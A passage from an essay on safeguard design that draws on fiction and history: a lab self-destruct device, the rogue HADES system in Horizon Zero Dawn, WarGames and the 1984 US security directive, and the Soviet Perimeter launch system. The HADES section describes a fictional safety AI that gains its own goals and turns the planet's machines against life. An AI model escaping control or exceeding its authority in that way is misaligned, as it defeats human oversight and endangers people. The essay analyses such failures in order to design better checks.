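The device has some merit as a safeguard because it needs no help from scientists who may be dying, and a human can veto it. But an automatic and irreversible action is reasonable only if it is right for every hazard that could trigger it, and this laboratory exists to study organisms nobody understands. Real high-containment laboratories keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, filter the air that leaves and seal the doors. These measures contain an organism while people decide what to do. Delay also helped earlier in the story, when the scientists asked for a nuclear strike on the town where the organism landed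 and only the president's hesitation prevented a disaster.

The single key is also a weak point, and a second keyholder on another level would make a needless explosion less likely. That person could also wrongly cancel a necessary explosion, but this risk is much smaller with an organism that feeds on energy.

### A safeguard with too much power

The villain of the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) is HADES, a system built as a safeguard. In the game's past, military robots that consumed living things got out of control, and their maker had given them no back door for shutting them down. Scientists couldn't save humanity, so they built an AI called GAIA to disable the robots after everyone had died and then restore life on earth. Because GAIA's first attempts might fail, they gave it a subsidiary system, HADES, that would take control, wipe out a failed attempt and hand the planet back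 to GAIA to start again.

Centuries after life has returned, an unknown signal turns HADES into an independent AI, and it tries to carry out its task on a healthy planet. GAIA destroys itself to stop HADES, but HADES survives and sets out to wake the old robots. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter who has to find out what HADES is before she can defeat it. The twist works only if HADES was a reasonable precaution, so the writers had to give it a real purpose.

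Its purpose is sound by the standards of safety engineering. GAIA's designers made it care about life, so they couldn't rely on it to destroy a living world that wasn't working. They gave that job to a system with no attachment to the result, for the same reason that engineers don't give a safety trip a production target.

In every other respect, HADES is a bad design for a safeguard. A relief valve can only open, and the fallback controller in a Simplex system can only take actions its designers have checked. HADES can use a whole planet's machinery, and its one function is catastrophic in every situation except the one it was meant for. It is also complex enough to become an AI with plans of its own.

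Nobody would be alive to make the final decision, so the designers couldn't leave it to a person, but they could have made HADES's power temporary. For example, simple instruments could have measured oxygen in the air and permanently cut HADES's connection to the machines once the level had been healthy for a century. The instruments might cut the connection too early and leave GAIA with a failing world. But GAIA could keep trying to repair that world, whereas nobody could reverse a wrong decision by HADES.

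### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the US military finds that 22 per cent of its missile officers don't turn their keys when given an order they believe is real, so it replaces them with a computer. A teenager, David Lightman, reaches the computer over an ordinary telephone line and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer begins preparing for a real war. The generals can't unplug it because the equipment in the silos would treat the loss of signal as proof that headquarters had been destroyed, and would launch the missiles.

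Lightman helps to stop the computer by getting it to play noughts and crosses until it learns that some games have no winner. This ending leaves the world's safety to the main controller's judgement. The officers in the silos had been the independent safeguard. Their 22 per cent failure rate looked like a defect only because the military counted refusals to launch and not the false orders that a refusal might stop.

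The premise of *WarGames* is an air gap that was poorly maintained in practice. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* quotes Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, on the research help he got from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Officials claimed that the air-defence computers had no contact with the outside world, but Ware told Lasker that people left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the journalist Fred Kaplan said that Ware considered a computer completely secure only if nobody could use it.

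President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off memos, studies and meetings that led to a presidential directive on 17 September 1984.

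The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect sensitive unclassified information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage. It put the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the technical work, including assessing how easily outsiders could get into government systems. It told officials to start with computers connected to telecommunications networks.

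New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The timing supports a connection, since a draft of the directive, CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is catalogued as 1 September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question.

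But the directive's published text doesn't mention the film, and the directive continued programmes begun under an earlier one, PD-24. Ware had also been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years. The film probably brought an existing concern to the president's attention much sooner than would otherwise have happened.

Members of Congress objected to giving the NSA such wide authority over civilian computers, and passed a law that reduced it. According to MEL Magazine, privacy concerns kept the directive's main committee from ever forming. But at least part of the new structure operated, because the Systems Security Steering Group produced its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). The president signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

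*WarGames* also influenced criminal law. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from it while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law against hacking.

Evidence that *WarGames* made nuclear weapons safer is much weaker. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes both superpowers afterwards disconnected more of their systems and put more people in control. He offers no documents for this, and the published directive requires neither air gaps nor human control of missiles. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films shaped the president's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, but thinks *WarGames* strengthened a commitment Reagan already had.

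### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that people compare with the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Western writers often call Perimeter the Dead Hand. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) described it to American newspaper readers as a "doomsday system" that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders. He linked it to a test on 13 November 1984, in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. Smith goes further and calls it the real doomsday machine, with a computer at its centre.

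The best-documented account, Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), describes Perimeter more modestly, as one of several ways to deliver a launch order. If an attack had destroyed the normal links, special command missiles would take off and transmit the order directly to individual silos. The system therefore solved a communication problem, and did not necessarily make any decisions.

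In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack, and could still decide not to respond. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to issue the launch order, but only if the post confirmed explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

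| | The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter and the reserve command post |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | always armed | forces can't carry out a launch order |
| What triggers it | any nuclear attack, or an attempt to disarm it | explosions and the loss of the leadership, after a preliminary command |
| Who decides | nobody | someone in the chain of command, according to Podvig |
| What it does | covers the earth in radioactive fallout | launches the missiles that survive |

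Accounts differ most on who would decide whether to launch. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), described a system that stayed dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of a nuclear explosion and for working links to the General Staff. In the book extract in Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a junior officer in a bunker makes the final decision. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, a description that fits a system with or without such an officer.

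Podvig reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode. Leaders would have activated it in a period of high tension and told the enemy they had done so. Its planners thus understood the flaw in the film's doomsday machine, which nobody outside the Soviet leadership knows about. But the idea didn't win enough support, and according to the documents, the system never operated this way.

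This is better evidence than the early press reports, but Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the staff of the reserve post had, and his documents can't show how Russia runs the system now. The blog Russian Defense Policy quotes the retired general Viktor Yesin as saying that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but he doesn't say whether a person makes the final decision.

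The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too, which seems to repeat the film's joke. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says the Soviets built it partly to deter themselves. Leaders who feared losing the power to retaliate would be tempted to launch as soon as a radar showed incoming missiles. If they trusted Perimeter, they could wait and find out whether the alarm was real. This benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about Perimeter. Similarly, the robot approaching a wall can wait longer before braking if it has better brakes.

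Podvig's account of Soviet planning supports this reading. The planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles in an attack and still be able to retaliate, so they were under little pressure to fire first. On 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened, Soviet satellites gave a false warning of several American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. But if the procedure worked as Podvig describes, the leaders would normally have waited for an explosion before retaliating, even if Petrov had believed the warning.

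Perimeter still had a weakness. The reserve post had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership had been lost, but a single accidental nuclear explosion at the command centre in Moscow would have satisfied both conditions. The remaining safeguards would have been the need for the preliminary command, if the leaders hadn't already sent it, and the judgement of the people in the bunker.

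Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could have shown that they achieved this. Requiring a person to assess the situation didn't prove this either, but it added one check that didn't depend on the same sensors and links working as designed.
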